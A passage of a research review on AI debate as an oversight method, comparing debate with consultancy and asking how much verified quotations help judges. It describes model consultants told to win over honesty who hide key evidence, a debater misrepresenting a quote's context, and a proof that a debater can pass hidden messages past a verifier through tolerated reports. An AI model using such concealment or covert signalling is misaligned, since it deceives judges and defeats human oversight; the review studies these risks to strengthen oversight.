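These figures also combine honest and dishonest debaters. A stronger model probably copies more accurately whichever answer it defends, so the judge sees more genuine quotations for the wrong answer too. Longer quotations may still help, since they can show more of who is speaking and what is happening. But once both debaters copy accurately, the verification marks no longer help the judge decide whom to trust, and the choice of quotations matters more.

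### Why do judges still choose the wrong answer?

Human judges in Khan and colleagues' main experiment made 161 mistakes in 953 judgments. They were wrong in 12% of debates (about 57) and 22% of consultancies (about 104). The researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story for each mistake, then labelled its causes. Michael and colleagues did the same for the 24 debates and 25 consultancies between people that their judges got wrong.

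A mistake can have several causes, so the percentages in each column don't add up to 100. In Khan and colleagues' debates, they add up to 183, an average of nearly two causes per mistake. A dash means the category didn't apply or the team didn't use it.

| Cause of the wrong decision | Debate, GPT-4-Turbo (Khan) | Debate, people (Michael) | Consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo (Khan) | Consultancy, people (Michael) |
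|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest side used the evidence poorly | 67% | 46% | 13% | 20% |
| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent's arguments | 26% | 21% | – | 0% |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotations | 26% | – | 5% | – |
| Judge was inattentive | 25% | 38% | 11% | 20% |
| Intuition misled the judge | 5% | 29% | 3% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | – | 25% | – | 8% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | – | 74% | 52% |

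The most common problem in debates was the honest debater's choice of evidence. Khan and colleagues report that the story often contained a line that clearly supported the correct answer or disproved an opponent's claim, but the honest debater didn't quote it. Honest debaters also repeated old quotations when they should have looked for new ones. Poor use of evidence contributed to about 8 wrong decisions in every 100 debates (67% of 12%), while inattentive judges contributed to about 3. Judges therefore seem to use the quotations they receive reasonably well, and more often go wrong because they never receive the best one.

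Experienced human debaters had the same difficulty. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, poor use of evidence by the honest debater contributed to 11 of the 24 mistakes (46%). With so few mistakes, the difference between 46% and 67% could easily be chance, and the two teams may have applied their labels differently.

Some answers are hard to support with any short quotation, partly because of how the experimenters chose the questions. Michael and colleagues left out questions that readers said they could answer from a sentence or two of the story, because a single quotation might have settled them. Khan and colleagues also set a minimum for how much context a question required. In 14% of the wrong debate judgments in their study, the correct answer depended on large inferences or guesses that went beyond the text.

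In a third of the wrong debate decisions in Michael and colleagues' experiments, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after switching answers, so the debaters could not respond to the argument or quotation that had persuaded the judge. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three, partly to stop judges from ending debates too early.

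In consultancies, by contrast, the judge usually failed because a dishonest consultant hid the important evidence. If half of the consultants argued for the wrong answer, this happened in about a third of those sessions in Khan and colleagues' experiment and about a quarter in Michael and colleagues'. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy also varied much more between judges with dishonest consultants than in debates. Some people may be better at questioning a consultant, but each judge saw only about 11 dishonest ones, so luck would account for some of the spread.

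Michael and colleagues see these mistakes as further support for their view that greater skill helps debate and harms consultancy, since honest debaters should choose better evidence and consultants should hide it better. But Michael and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest debaters would become more skilled too, and the error analyses can't show how much difference that would make. A researcher with the story open can find a line that the honest debater should have quoted, but would find it much harder to work out which misleading argument a dishonest debater should have tried and whether the judge would have believed it.

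Hindsight is another problem, because the researchers knew the correct answer when they looked for a better quotation. They also couldn't check whether that quotation would have changed the judge's mind. Finally, they labelled only the wrong decisions, and honest debaters may choose poor quotations just as often in debates they win. If so, the labels would exaggerate how many mistakes better quotations could prevent.

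### A wrong answer supported by genuine quotations

Khan and colleagues' full transcript of the consultancy about Haron Gorka shows how a consultant can keep evidence from a judge. The correct answer was that nobody in town knows Gorka because he is an interstellar visitor.

The consultant, arguing for the false name, opened by quoting a post office worker who says "I don't know any Haron Gorka". It added a line from the narration that, as far as the townspeople were concerned, Gorka did not exist. These quotations show that nobody knows Gorka, which we already know from the question, but they don't explain why.

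The judge noticed the gap and asked whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor without the townspeople knowing. The consultant conceded that he might be, but objected that nothing in the text suggests the townspeople are aware of such a visitor. This objection was irrelevant because the judge had asked about a visitor they don't know about. The consultant then quoted the post office worker again.

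The judge next asked for evidence that Haron Gorka isn't his real name, and suggested that he might simply be a recluse. The consultant had none. It argued that even a recluse would be known to some official, and quoted the post office worker a third time. The judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence, the lowest the interface allowed, and explained that there didn't seem to be any evidence of an interstellar visitor.

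Two sentences in the story, 20 words in total, would have directly answered the judge's first question. A character describes centuries of travel, "visiting every habitable star system from our home near Canopus", and immediately complains that Haron is too demanding. This connects Haron Gorka by name to people from another star.

The consultant had read the story but had no reason to quote this line. It was told to choose quotations that supported its own answer more than the other one, and to remember that the main objective was to win, "not absolute honesty". A debater defending the correct answer would have had a reason to quote the line. In the second round, debaters were told to list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument and find the best quotations to disprove it. The debater could also have searched the story for the right line, while the judge had to guess what to ask for.

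A judge can also learn more from the absence of contrary evidence when there is an opponent. If a judge asks a consultant for evidence against its answer and gets none, the consultant may be honest and have none to give, or dishonest and hiding it. Khan and colleagues point out that judges find it very difficult to tell which.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all consultants are honest and have no contrary evidence to show, while the dishonest ones hide theirs 90% of the time. For every 100 honest consultants who show no contrary evidence, 90 dishonest ones also show none. When a consultant shows none, the judge can therefore be only 100 ÷ 190, or 53%, sure that the answer is correct. Now suppose that an opponent finds and quotes the contrary evidence 80% of the time when it exists. For every 100 correct answers with no contrary evidence quoted against them, there are 20 wrong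 ones, so the judge can be 100 ÷ 120, or 83%, sure that such an answer is correct. The real benefit would be smaller, because a dishonest opponent can often find a misleading quotation to use against a correct answer.

Michael and colleagues found that in some cases, judges without an opposing debater to help them could still get the right evidence out of a dishonest consultant by questioning carefully. Model judges also seem to benefit from asking more questions. When Khan and colleagues ran consultancies for up to six rounds, their model judges became more accurate in the later rounds, possibly because they became less inclined to believe the consultant. The extra questions also made honest consultants less persuasive, so the judges had partly just become more suspicious in general.

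Having an opponent doesn't guarantee that the judge will see the right quotation either. In the last round of the debate about Paul, the dishonest debater claimed that the narrator asks Paul what he is doing on Earth and that Paul replies with the speech about thrill tourists. The narrator does ask that question, but the next words in the story are Paul's reply about the meat trust. The honest debater had quoted that reply in every round but had never included the question. Starting the quotation one line earlier, at "What're you doing here on Earth?", would have added nine words and shown which speech was the answer.

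### Can true statements influence a judge who decides correctly?

A debater's choice among true statements may matter even when the judge reaches the right verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) examine this possibility in a mathematical model of debate with no quotations or human judges. One debater works through a long computation and, at each step, reports the probability that the next digit will be a 1. A second debater can challenge any report. A verifier, acting as judge, then tests the challenged report by sampling and accepts it if it is close enough to the true probability.

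That tolerance lets the reporting debater send a hidden message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true probability is 60% at every step and that the verifier accepts anything from 59% to 61%. The debater could lean towards 61% to signal "yes" and towards 59% to signal "no" about something unrelated to the debate. A single report reveals very little, but Holland and colleagues prove that the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though every report is accurate enough to pass and the verdict is still correct.

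They also propose a partial remedy, in which the second debater checks for a consistent lean across several rounds as well as for errors in single reports. This reduces how far the first debater can lean without losing, but it takes more work from the verifier and doesn't eliminate the hidden message.

The proof concerns how much information the debate contains, not whether the verifier notices it or changes their beliefs because of it, so it does not show that a debater can manipulate a person with true statements. Still, a debater choosing quotations from a story has similar freedom, and a quote checker examines each quotation separately. A debater could defend the correct answer with lines that all happen to show one character in a bad light, and the judge might come away with an unfair view of that character. This would still count as a success in the hidden-passage debate experiments,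 which only score whether the judge picked the right answer.

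## How much of the gain comes from verifying quotes?

Genuine quotes from the story probably account for much of what judges gain from a hidden-passage debate, but nobody has measured how much of that gain comes from verifying them. In the closest test, Khan and colleagues took away the debaters' quotes, and a model judge became less accurate. This removed the verification along with the quotes, so the test can't separate their effects. Verification also doesn't explain why debate failed in 2022 and worked later, because the quotes in 2022 were genuine too.

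### Four ways a verified quote could help

A verified quote could help the judge in four ways:

- The judge sees some of the story.
- The judge knows that the words are genuine, because debaters can't pass off anything else as a quotation.
- Marks tell the judge which of a debater's quotations are genuine and which are not.
- An opponent can answer with other extracts from the same story.

An experiment can include extracts, marks showing which extracts are verified, or an opposing debater without including all three. If debaters could quote freely and nobody checked, the judge would see extracts but couldn't rely on them. The writers in 2022 highlighted their snippets in the passage itself, so every snippet was genuine and the judge needed no marks. A judge who questions a consultant sees extracts and marks, but there is no opposing debater to supply other extracts.

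In the debate about Eddie and Teena, for example, a judge with a quote checker but no opposing debater would have been left with a genuine but misleading speech about isotopes.

The pixel experiment by Irving and colleagues gives some idea of how much the choice of evidence can matter. According to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, the classifier scored about 59% on random pixels. The pixels were genuine in both cases, so the 30-point gain with debate came from letting rival agents choose them.

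Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test with a story, which would compare the debaters' quotations with random extracts of the same length. Random extracts would probably do badly, because the human debates run by Michael and colleagues revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, and a random 3.5% would usually miss the decisive line.

### How far should a quotation move the judge?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can show what a guarantee of genuineness is worth:

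odds after the quotation = odds before × (chance of seeing it if the answer is correct ÷ chance of seeing it if the answer is incorrect)

In an example with invented numbers, a judge starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, and then sees a debater quote a line that clearly supports its answer. The story contains such a line for 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If debaters can quote only what is in the story, the odds become 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3 to 1, and the judge should be 75% confident in the answer.

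Now suppose that debaters can invent quotations and the judge can't tell. A debater who finds no suitable line can make one up, and the judge's confidence should depend on how often debaters do this:

| When debaters find no genuine line | Clear quotation for a correct answer | Clear quotation for an incorrect answer | Judge's confidence after seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can't invent one | 90% | 30% | 75% |
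| They invent one half the time | 95% | 65% | 59% |
| They always invent one | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the last row the quotation is worthless, even though 90% of the quotations for correct answers are genuine. Models that have learned to be honest may be closer to the middle row, where debaters sometimes refrain from lying. Verification would then matter less than with debaters who invent a quotation whenever it would help them.

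Suppose consultants can quote only genuine lines, and the judge accepts an answer when there is a clear quotation and rejects it otherwise. With the same numbers, the judge would be right ½ × (90% + 70%) = 80% of the time. If consultants always invent a quotation when they need one, the judge sees one every time and can only guess.

In this simple model, adding a second debater leaves the judge's accuracy at 80%. The honest debater alone has a clear quotation in 63% of debates (0.9 × 0.7), and the judge gets these right. In another 34%, either both debaters have one or neither does, so the judge guesses and is right half the time. This adds 17%, for a total of 80%. For debate to beat consultancy, the second debater has to do something the model leaves out, such as quoting a line that changes what the first quotation means.

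Marking quotations as verified differs slightly from guaranteeing that they are genuine, because a checker can reject genuine ones. Suppose copying errors make it reject one in ten genuine quotations, and the judge ignores those it rejects. The judge then sees a verified quotation for 81% of correct answers and 27% of incorrect ones. A verified quotation is still three times as likely to appear for a correct answer as for an incorrect one, but the consultant's judge sees fewer of them, and accuracy falls from 80% to 77%.

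A genuine quotation helps the judge only to the extent that stories contain better support for correct answers than for incorrect ones. If stories contained an equally convincing line for 70% of incorrect answers, a genuine quotation should raise the judge's confidence only to 56%. The experimenters deliberately chose incorrect answers with some support in the story, so genuine quotations may be weaker evidence in these experiments than for questions with less plausible incorrect answers.

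Arguments can also make a weak line look strong. The line about Si Pond's gold watch has little apparent connection to humility until a writer argues for one. If explanations raised the share of correct answers with a convincing quotation from 90% to 95%, and the share of incorrect answers with one from 30% to 50%, the judge's accuracy would fall from 80% to 72.5%, and the judge would do better with the quotations alone.

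### Taking away the quotes, then the arguments

Khan and colleagues found this pattern in an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what it contributes. GPT-4-Turbo acted as the judge and, with best-of-16 selection, as the debaters and consultants. The experimenters tried three versions of both debate and consultancy:

- **Arguments only:** debaters and consultants write arguments but can't use quotes.
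- **Quotes only:** they present quotes and write nothing else.
- **Quotes and arguments:** they do both, as in the main experiments.

In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with only quotes and least accurate with only arguments. Khan and colleagues describe accuracy with only quotes as much higher than with quotes and arguments together, but their text doesn't give figures for the differences. They think dishonest debaters can lie more easily without quotes, and that any freely written text helps whoever is defending the wrong answer. They still used quotes and arguments together in the main experiments, because this is more natural for human judges and closer to how people would use language models.

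Quotes improved the judge's accuracy even in consultancy, where there is no opponent to answer them with other extracts, so they don't help only by giving debaters something to refute. A dishonest consultant who can only quote the story has to find support in it, and may not find much.

In the main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo was right 48% of the time with no help and 76% after a debate with quotes and arguments, a gain of 28 points. If the ablation used questions of similar difficulty, quotes alone would have raised accuracy by more than 28 points and arguments alone by less.

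Even with exact figures for every version, the share of the gain due to quotes would depend on which versions are compared. Suppose accuracy was 60% with arguments only and 84% with quotes only (both invented). Adding quotes to arguments would then raise accuracy from 60% to 76%, a gain of 16 points. Giving quotes to a judge who had no help would raise it from 48% to 84%, a gain of 36 points. The smaller figure would be relevant to deciding whether debaters need a quote tool, and the larger one to deciding whether to show a judge only quotations.

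Quanta Magazine describes the experiment by Khan and colleagues as giving the judge verified quotes in some cases and not in others. The judges without verified quotes saw no quotes at all, so this comparison does not test verification alone. The article's accuracy figures, 76% with debate and 54% without, compare debate with consultancy, and the judge had verified quotes in both.

Best-of-16 selection may also have exaggerated the damage from removing quotes. With no quotes to check, the preference model could choose the most convincing of a dishonest debater's 16 inventions. A debater that wrote only one version might mislead the judge less.

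It isn't clear that people would also do better with quotes alone. When debaters can only quote, the debate resembles a search in which two rivals pick out passages and the judge works out the answer. This suits a judge like GPT-4-Turbo, which reads as well as the debaters because it is the same model. Some quotes may also have settled the question without any explanation. A person, or any judge less capable than the debaters, might struggle with a handful of lines about unfamiliar characters. Human judges said they relied mainly on quotes, but they also had the debaters' explanations.

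### Has anyone hidden the marks?

Measuring the effect of the marks requires debates in which debaters can quote but the judge can't see which quotations passed the check. No published hidden-passage experiment seems to have included such debates. Kenton and colleagues adapted their judge instructions from Khan and colleagues, keeping the marks and the warning not to trust anything in ordinary quotation marks. The debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also had a quote checker.

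Khan and colleagues came closest to measuring the gain from verifying quotes when they altered the marks on one debater's quotes. Their test shows that false marks do harm, but measuring how much correct marks help would require a comparison with debates in which neither side's quotes are marked. Under the earlier prompt, the judge seemed to ignore the marks, so it resembled a judge who can't see them. But the revised prompt also gave the judge advice on weighing quotes, and that advice could explain a difference in results between the prompts.

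Hiding the verification marks might make little difference with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater, because most of its quotations were genuine and the experimenters could simply tell the judge so. The marks should matter more in debates between weaker models.

A checker can also discourage debaters from inventing quotations, but measuring that effect would need a separate experiment. Experimenters could measure how the checker's marks affect the judge by removing them from finished debates and showing the same arguments to new judges. To measure the effect on the debaters, they would have to tell the debaters that nobody will check their quotations, and hide the marks from the preference model that selects the arguments. If debaters then invented many more quotations, most of the checker's value could lie in preventing false ones, even if the judge rarely saw a quotation that failed the check.

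### The early and later designs compared

The 2022 experiments differ from the later ones in many ways besides how debaters quoted. The table compares the two experiments by Parrish and colleagues with Michael and colleagues' debates between people and Khan and colleagues' human-judged debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo.

| | One turn (2022) | Two turns (2022) | Human debaters (2023) | GPT-4-Turbo debaters (2024) |
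|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the passage | Whole passage | Whole passage | Quotes only | Quotes only |
| Time | 90 seconds, plus 30 to choose | Up to 5 minutes for each of two decisions | No limit | At least 9 minutes on average |
| Turns | One argument per side | Argument and counter-argument | 2.7 rounds on average; the judge decides when to stop | Three rounds |
| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes | In some debates |
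| Judges | 194 online workers who passed a reading test | Best 16 of 32 in a pilot | 19 people, mostly student debaters and researchers | 21 of 30, chosen for agreement and good explanations |
| Source of quotes | Writers highlight them in the passage | Writers highlight them in the passage | Debaters select certified quotes | Software checks the model's quotations |
| Accuracy with debate | 67.7–71.7% | 72.2% | 84% | 88% |
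| Comparison | Passage and snippets: 72.3–74.0% | Passage and snippets: 74.8% | Consultancy: 74% | Consultancy: 78%; no help: 60% |

The ranges for the one-turn experiment cover its three groups of questions. The two-turn figures are for the simple payment scheme after the counter-arguments. The nine-minute average is the total time judges spent in Khan and colleagues' study, more than a thousand hours, divided by all 6,476 judgments, including those from earlier trials.

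The accuracies in different columns aren't directly comparable. Michael and colleagues say this about their own results and those from 2022, because the methods for hiding the story and choosing the questions differed slightly. The gap within each column between debate and the condition it is compared with is more informative, but that condition also differs between columns.

### Does verification explain the contrast?

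If verification explained why the later debates worked, the 2022 debates should have lacked it. They didn't, because every snippet was genuine.

Verification doesn't explain the gap between debate and consultancy in the later experiments either, because consultants could also show verified quotes. Human consultants showed the judge more of the story than debaters did, yet Michael and colleagues estimate that each round of debate gave the judge 0.09 bits of information, compared with 0.01 for a round of consultancy. (A judge who goes from 50% confidence to certainty in the right answer gains one bit.)

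The results differ partly because debate was compared with different things. In 2022, judges in both conditions had genuine snippets, so the result measured what the arguments added. The later experiments with human judges compared debate to judging without help or with a consultant, and nobody tested human judges who had the quotes but not the arguments. Debate could therefore do better than either alternative even if the arguments made judges less accurate than they would have been with the quotes alone.

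Of the later tests, the ablation by Khan and colleagues most resembles those of 2022. In both the 2022 tests and this ablation, judges who had genuine extracts did no better when they also had arguments. Adding extracts raised accuracy, both for people who already had the passage and for a model that already had arguments.

This agreement is suggestive, but the two results may have different causes. The 2022 participants had little time, and reading an argument left them less for the passage. GPT-4-Turbo had no time limit, but it may be too easily persuaded. The small loss in the two-turn experiment also wasn't statistically significant. People who can't see the story and have plenty of time might still benefit from arguments, especially when a debater uses them to explain why an opponent's quotation is misleading.

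Verification could still be necessary for the later gains. Judges in 2022 could look up a doubtful claim, while judges who couldn't see the story had to trust either the debaters or the checker. If Michael and colleagues had allowed invented quotations, their judges might have done no better than chance. Both groups of experiments used genuine extracts, so verification couldn't explain the difference between their results, but it could explain why hiding the story didn't ruin the later debates.

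### Other differences between the experiments

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their debates worked and the 2022 debates didn't: the judge couldn't see the passage, the debates could always continue, and the judge could ask questions. Julian Michael repeated the first two when he defended the result online.

The judge's questions probably don't explain the gain. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, questions made no difference to human judges' accuracy, and model judges were less accurate when a model asked questions during the debate.

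The number of turns doesn't explain much of the gain either, since extra turns made no clear difference in 2022 and didn't help Khan and colleagues' model judges. Khan and colleagues' human judges did well even though debates were fixed at three rounds, so nobody could answer the final arguments. This suggests that debate can help without being open-ended. Open-ended debate may still work better, because the prospect of another round may keep debaters honest, as Michael and colleagues argue.

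Khan and colleagues suspect that extra rounds don't help model judges because dishonest debaters become more persuasive as the debate goes on. They expect that better quotations from the honest debater would reduce the problem. However, the preference model's ratings favoured the honest debater more in later rounds, so it isn't clear what happens in a long debate.

Hiding the passage is a better explanation, because judges who can skim the story need the debaters less. Michael expects the benefits of debate to grow as the gap in knowledge grows, and he considers even a hidden story a small gap. In Quanta Magazine, Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate, asks what the debaters know more about than the judge. In these experiments, they know more about the contents of one story, and in 2022 the judge could read part of that story too.

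Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Experimenters could show the same finished debates to three groups of judges, giving one group no access to the story, one 90 seconds with it, and one five minutes. Some judges in each group would need to see only the quotes from the debate. If Michael is right, arguments should help most when judges have no access to the story and help less as access increases.

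Pay also gave judges different reasons to take their time. Judges in the debates between people earned the same hourly wage however long they took. In the one-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues paid online workers 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents for a correct answer, so a worker who was right 72% of the time earned about 44 cents a question. Counting only time on the clock, a worker who finished in 57 seconds (the median with arguments) instead of using all 90 earned over 50% more per hour. These workers had a good financial reason not to study the arguments, though the better-paid and more carefully chosen judges in the two-turn experiment didn't benefit from arguments either.

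The writers' pay may also have mattered. In the one-turn experiment, writers earned a larger bonus for defending incorrect answers, which gave them more reason to work on the misleading arguments. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, gave honest and dishonest debaters nearly identical instructions. But when Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the 2022 arguments, they found those for correct answers slightly better, so the difference in pay can't have distorted the arguments very much.

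Better debaters don't obviously explain the change between 2022 and 2023. People wrote the arguments in 2022, and people also debated in the most successful 2023 experiment. The student debaters in 2023 may have argued better than the freelance writers in 2022, but the freelancers had been chosen for their writing, and their arguments got good ratings. Quanta Magazine mistakenly attributes the 2022 arguments to language models, which would suggest that debate began to work once models improved.

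An experiment with human judges and a hidden story could show how much the quotes contribute. It would need five groups of judges, who get no help, only quotes, only arguments, both, or both without the marks that show which quotes are verified. Khan and colleagues have already measured human accuracy with no help (60%) and with quotes and arguments (88%), though on different questions. The missing scores would show whether people, like GPT-4-Turbo, are more accurate when the debaters can only quote.

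## What happens when there is no text to quote?

Researchers have also held debates about mathematics, science and logic, with no hidden text to quote. Debate usually still beats consultancy on these questions, but it improves on judges answering alone by much less than it does when there is a hidden text, and some judges become less accurate. The lack of verified quotes may be part of the reason. But a judge who has the same information as the debaters also needs less help, so the smaller gain doesn't show how much the quotes helped.

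### Nine sets of questions

Kenton and colleagues ran debates between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from Google, on 128 questions from each of nine datasets. The datasets fall into three groups:

- **Extractive tasks:** the debaters can read and quote a text that the judge can't see. The texts are QuALITY stories, Wikipedia articles that answer yes-or-no questions, and experts' explanations of the answers to GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.
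- **Closed tasks:** everyone sees the question and the two answers, and there is no text. The five datasets cover school mathematics, logic, common misconceptions, exam questions from many subjects, and GPQA without the explanations.
- **Multimodal task:** everyone sees a college-level question and the images that go with it.

One closed question asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The two answers are short computer programs. A judge can work out that Joy reads 24 pages an hour and needs five hours, then look for the program that gives this result. The debaters might help a weak judge with the arithmetic, but they have no information that the judge lacks.

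Four models acted as judges. Kenton and colleagues show the accuracies in charts without exact values, but they report which differences were statistically significant. Debate beat consultancy in both the extractive and the closed group. The comparison with a judge who answers alone was less favourable:

| Judge | Extractive tasks: debate compared with answering alone | Closed tasks: debate compared with answering alone |
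|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges for the closed tasks. Both are weaker than the debaters, while Gemma 7B is probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro suggest that debate helps slightly or not at all. Only one of four comparisons shows a significant gain, which could be due to chance. On the questions with images, where Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11).

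According to Kenton and colleagues, Khan and colleagues had already tried debate on some other datasets without a hidden text, and found that it did no better than letting the judge answer directly. The judge in those tests was the same model as the debaters. Such a judge already knows whatever the debaters know, so it has little to learn from them, and the dishonest debater may talk it out of a correct answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about how debate works when the judge knows less than the debaters.

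### Two changes at once

When experimenters move from a hidden story to a closed question, the debaters lose their quotes and the judge also loses a handicap. The experiments described so far cover all four combinations:

| | Debaters can show genuine extracts | Debaters can't show extracts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge can't see the text | Most hidden-passage debates: large gain over no help | Arguments-only debates in Khan and colleagues' ablation: less accurate than with quotes |
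| Judge has the same information as the debaters | Experiments of 2022: extracts helped, arguments didn't | Closed tasks: a small gain, no gain or a loss |

Story debates (top left of this table) and closed tasks (bottom right) differ in both conditions. The top row is a better guide to what quotes contribute, because the judge can't see the story in either cell.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage. They take this to suggest that some of the gain in hidden-passage debates comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking of answers. The ablation makes this plausible, but the contrast between hidden and visible passages doesn't establish it, because a judge who can see the passage needs less help of any kind.

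Kenton and colleagues cite the ablation and conclude that quote verification contributes more to the judge's accuracy than the arguments do. The ablation supports this claim about the quotes, but not about verifying them. Kenton and colleagues also doubt that a person supervising a much more capable AI system would have a tool like the quote checker.

Part of the difference in gains comes from how much room each judge had to improve. Without help, GPT-4-Turbo was right 48% of the time on hidden stories, and debate added 28 points out of a possible 52. On questions about little-known technologies, Carro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 was right 84.8% of the time before a debate and 90.4% afterwards (p = 0.044), a gain of 5.6 points out of a possible 15 or so. Debate removed 54% of the judge's mistakes in the first case and 37% in the second, so the two results are closer than they look.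 But other judges didn't benefit. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop was not quite significant (p = 0.068).

The debaters' own knowledge might also differ between tasks. An honest debater who has read a story can usually find support for the correct answer, but one who can't solve a physics problem may have nothing useful to tell the judge. When Kenton and colleagues let the debater model choose an answer, it chose correctly on 88% of the extractive questions and 84% of the closed ones, so a difference in knowledge probably isn't the main reason for their results.

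The two versions of GPQA come closest to separating these effects. The judge sees the same science question in both versions and never sees the expert's explanation. Only the debaters' access to the explanation changes. But the explanation also tells both debaters which answer is correct and why, so any improvement could come from quoting it or from understanding the problem better. Experimenters could separate these two causes by letting the debaters read the explanation but not quote it.

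### Were the judges short of evidence?

Kenton and colleagues examined 24 closed debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged incorrectly. Few of the errors occurred because the judge couldn't tell whether a debater's facts were true, which suggests that missing quotes aren't the main problem in closed tasks.

Twelve of the debates were about logic puzzles. Each puzzle states some premises, such as that Fae is a cat, and asks whether a conclusion about Fae follows. The judge made a logical error in 11 of them. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use that information. A quote checker couldn't have helped, because the judge could already see all the premises.

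The other twelve came from TruthfulQA, the dataset about common misconceptions. Six of these questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing an interpretation that suited the assigned answer. The honest debater argued badly in two debates, and the judge was inattentive in two and made a logical error in one. The judge needed verified outside information to decide only one of the twelve.

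So in just 1 of the 24 debates, the judge clearly lacked the kind of evidence that a verified quote provides. In the hidden-passage debates of Khan and colleagues, by contrast, the honest debater's poor use of evidence contributed to 67% of the wrong decisions. The closed sample is small and includes only two datasets. Its judge was also as capable as the debaters, and a weaker judge might make different mistakes.

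A judge's own knowledge can also take the place of verification. In one consultancy that Kenton and colleagues print in full, the consultant has to argue that an AI first beat a professional at Go in 1996, not 2016. The judge asks for the names of the program and the player, and for a source. The consultant mentions a program called Handtalk but never names the player or gives a source, and the judge chooses 2016.

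The earlier date seemed doubtful because the judge already knew about the famous victory of 2016. A judge asking about a hidden story has no such knowledge, and a consultant who could invent quotations might have answered all of those questions convincingly.

Even when debaters have a text, the judge may not need much of it. One of the Wikipedia debates is about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. The dishonest debater quotes a sentence saying that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct, and claims this makes them essentially the same. A judge could reject this either by knowing a little anatomy or just by reading the quote carefully. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that models probably know more about such factual questions than about QuALITY stories, which makes the extracts less important.

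### Does the abstract claim too much?

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* asks in its abstract whether weaker models can assess stronger ones, and concludes that its results are encouraging evidence for "aligning models with debate in the absence of ground truth". A reader could easily take this to cover any question a person can't answer without help, including the kinds of closed question on which debate later helped little.

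In the experiments, "weaker" means only that the judge hasn't read the story. Khan and colleagues say this in the abstract and describe the judges as otherwise equally capable, but the abstract never mentions quotes. They wait until the discussion at the end to say that their results apply only when debaters can give the judge verified evidence.

They also expect useful forms of debate to rely on evidence that suits the subject. Debaters might run simulations in mathematics, cite experimental data in physics or quote published papers on scientific questions. They warn that a strong model may have learned things that it can't easily cite and that no tool can easily verify. This partly answers the objection, since they clearly didn't expect debate to work equally well without evidence. Still, many people read only the abstract, and it would have given them a more accurate impression if it had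 included the condition.

Kenton et al. and Jiang et al. both object that hiding a text is an artificial way to make the judge weaker. This is a good reason to run closed tasks, but those tasks do not measure the value of quotes.

### Other kinds of evidence

A verified quote is useful because the judge doesn't have to trust the debater who presents it. Other kinds of evidence can have the same advantage, and Elasky and colleagues tested debates that allowed for such evidence. A strong model, the proposer, writes a computer program or solves a visual logic puzzle. A critic says whether it agrees with the solution, and then a weaker model, which can see both the problem and the solution, judges whether the solution is correct. If a program is faulty, the critic can give an input that produces the wrong output, and the judge can work through the program on that input to see whether the critic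 is right.

For comparison, Elasky and colleagues used a form of consultancy in which the proposer argues for its own solution, with no critic. This is a fairer test than ordinary consultancy because nobody has to defend an answer they think is wrong. They scored each judge by averaging how well it identified correct solutions and how well it identified incorrect ones, so a judge that approved everything would do badly.

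| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points (not significant) |

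Debate can therefore help a judge who has the same information as the debaters, even without quotes. In the three successful pairings, judges improved mainly by approving fewer incorrect solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Those judges also checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's view as an opinion to summarise. Because there were only five pairings and the two problems occurred together, it isn't possible to tell which mattered more.

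Software checks quotes for the judge, but when a critic claims that an input makes a program fail, the judge has to check the claim, and some judges didn't. Experimenters could build an equivalent of the quote checker that runs the critic's input and marks whether the program fails. If that helped the judges who had stopped checking, it would be more direct evidence for the value of verification than any comparison between stories and mathematics.

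Citations are weaker evidence than verified quotations. For their debates about COVID-19, Rahman and colleagues gave debaters and consultants relevant sources and told them to cite these properly. But the judge learns from a citation only where a claim is supposed to come from, and a judge who doesn't look up the source has to trust the debater's account of it.

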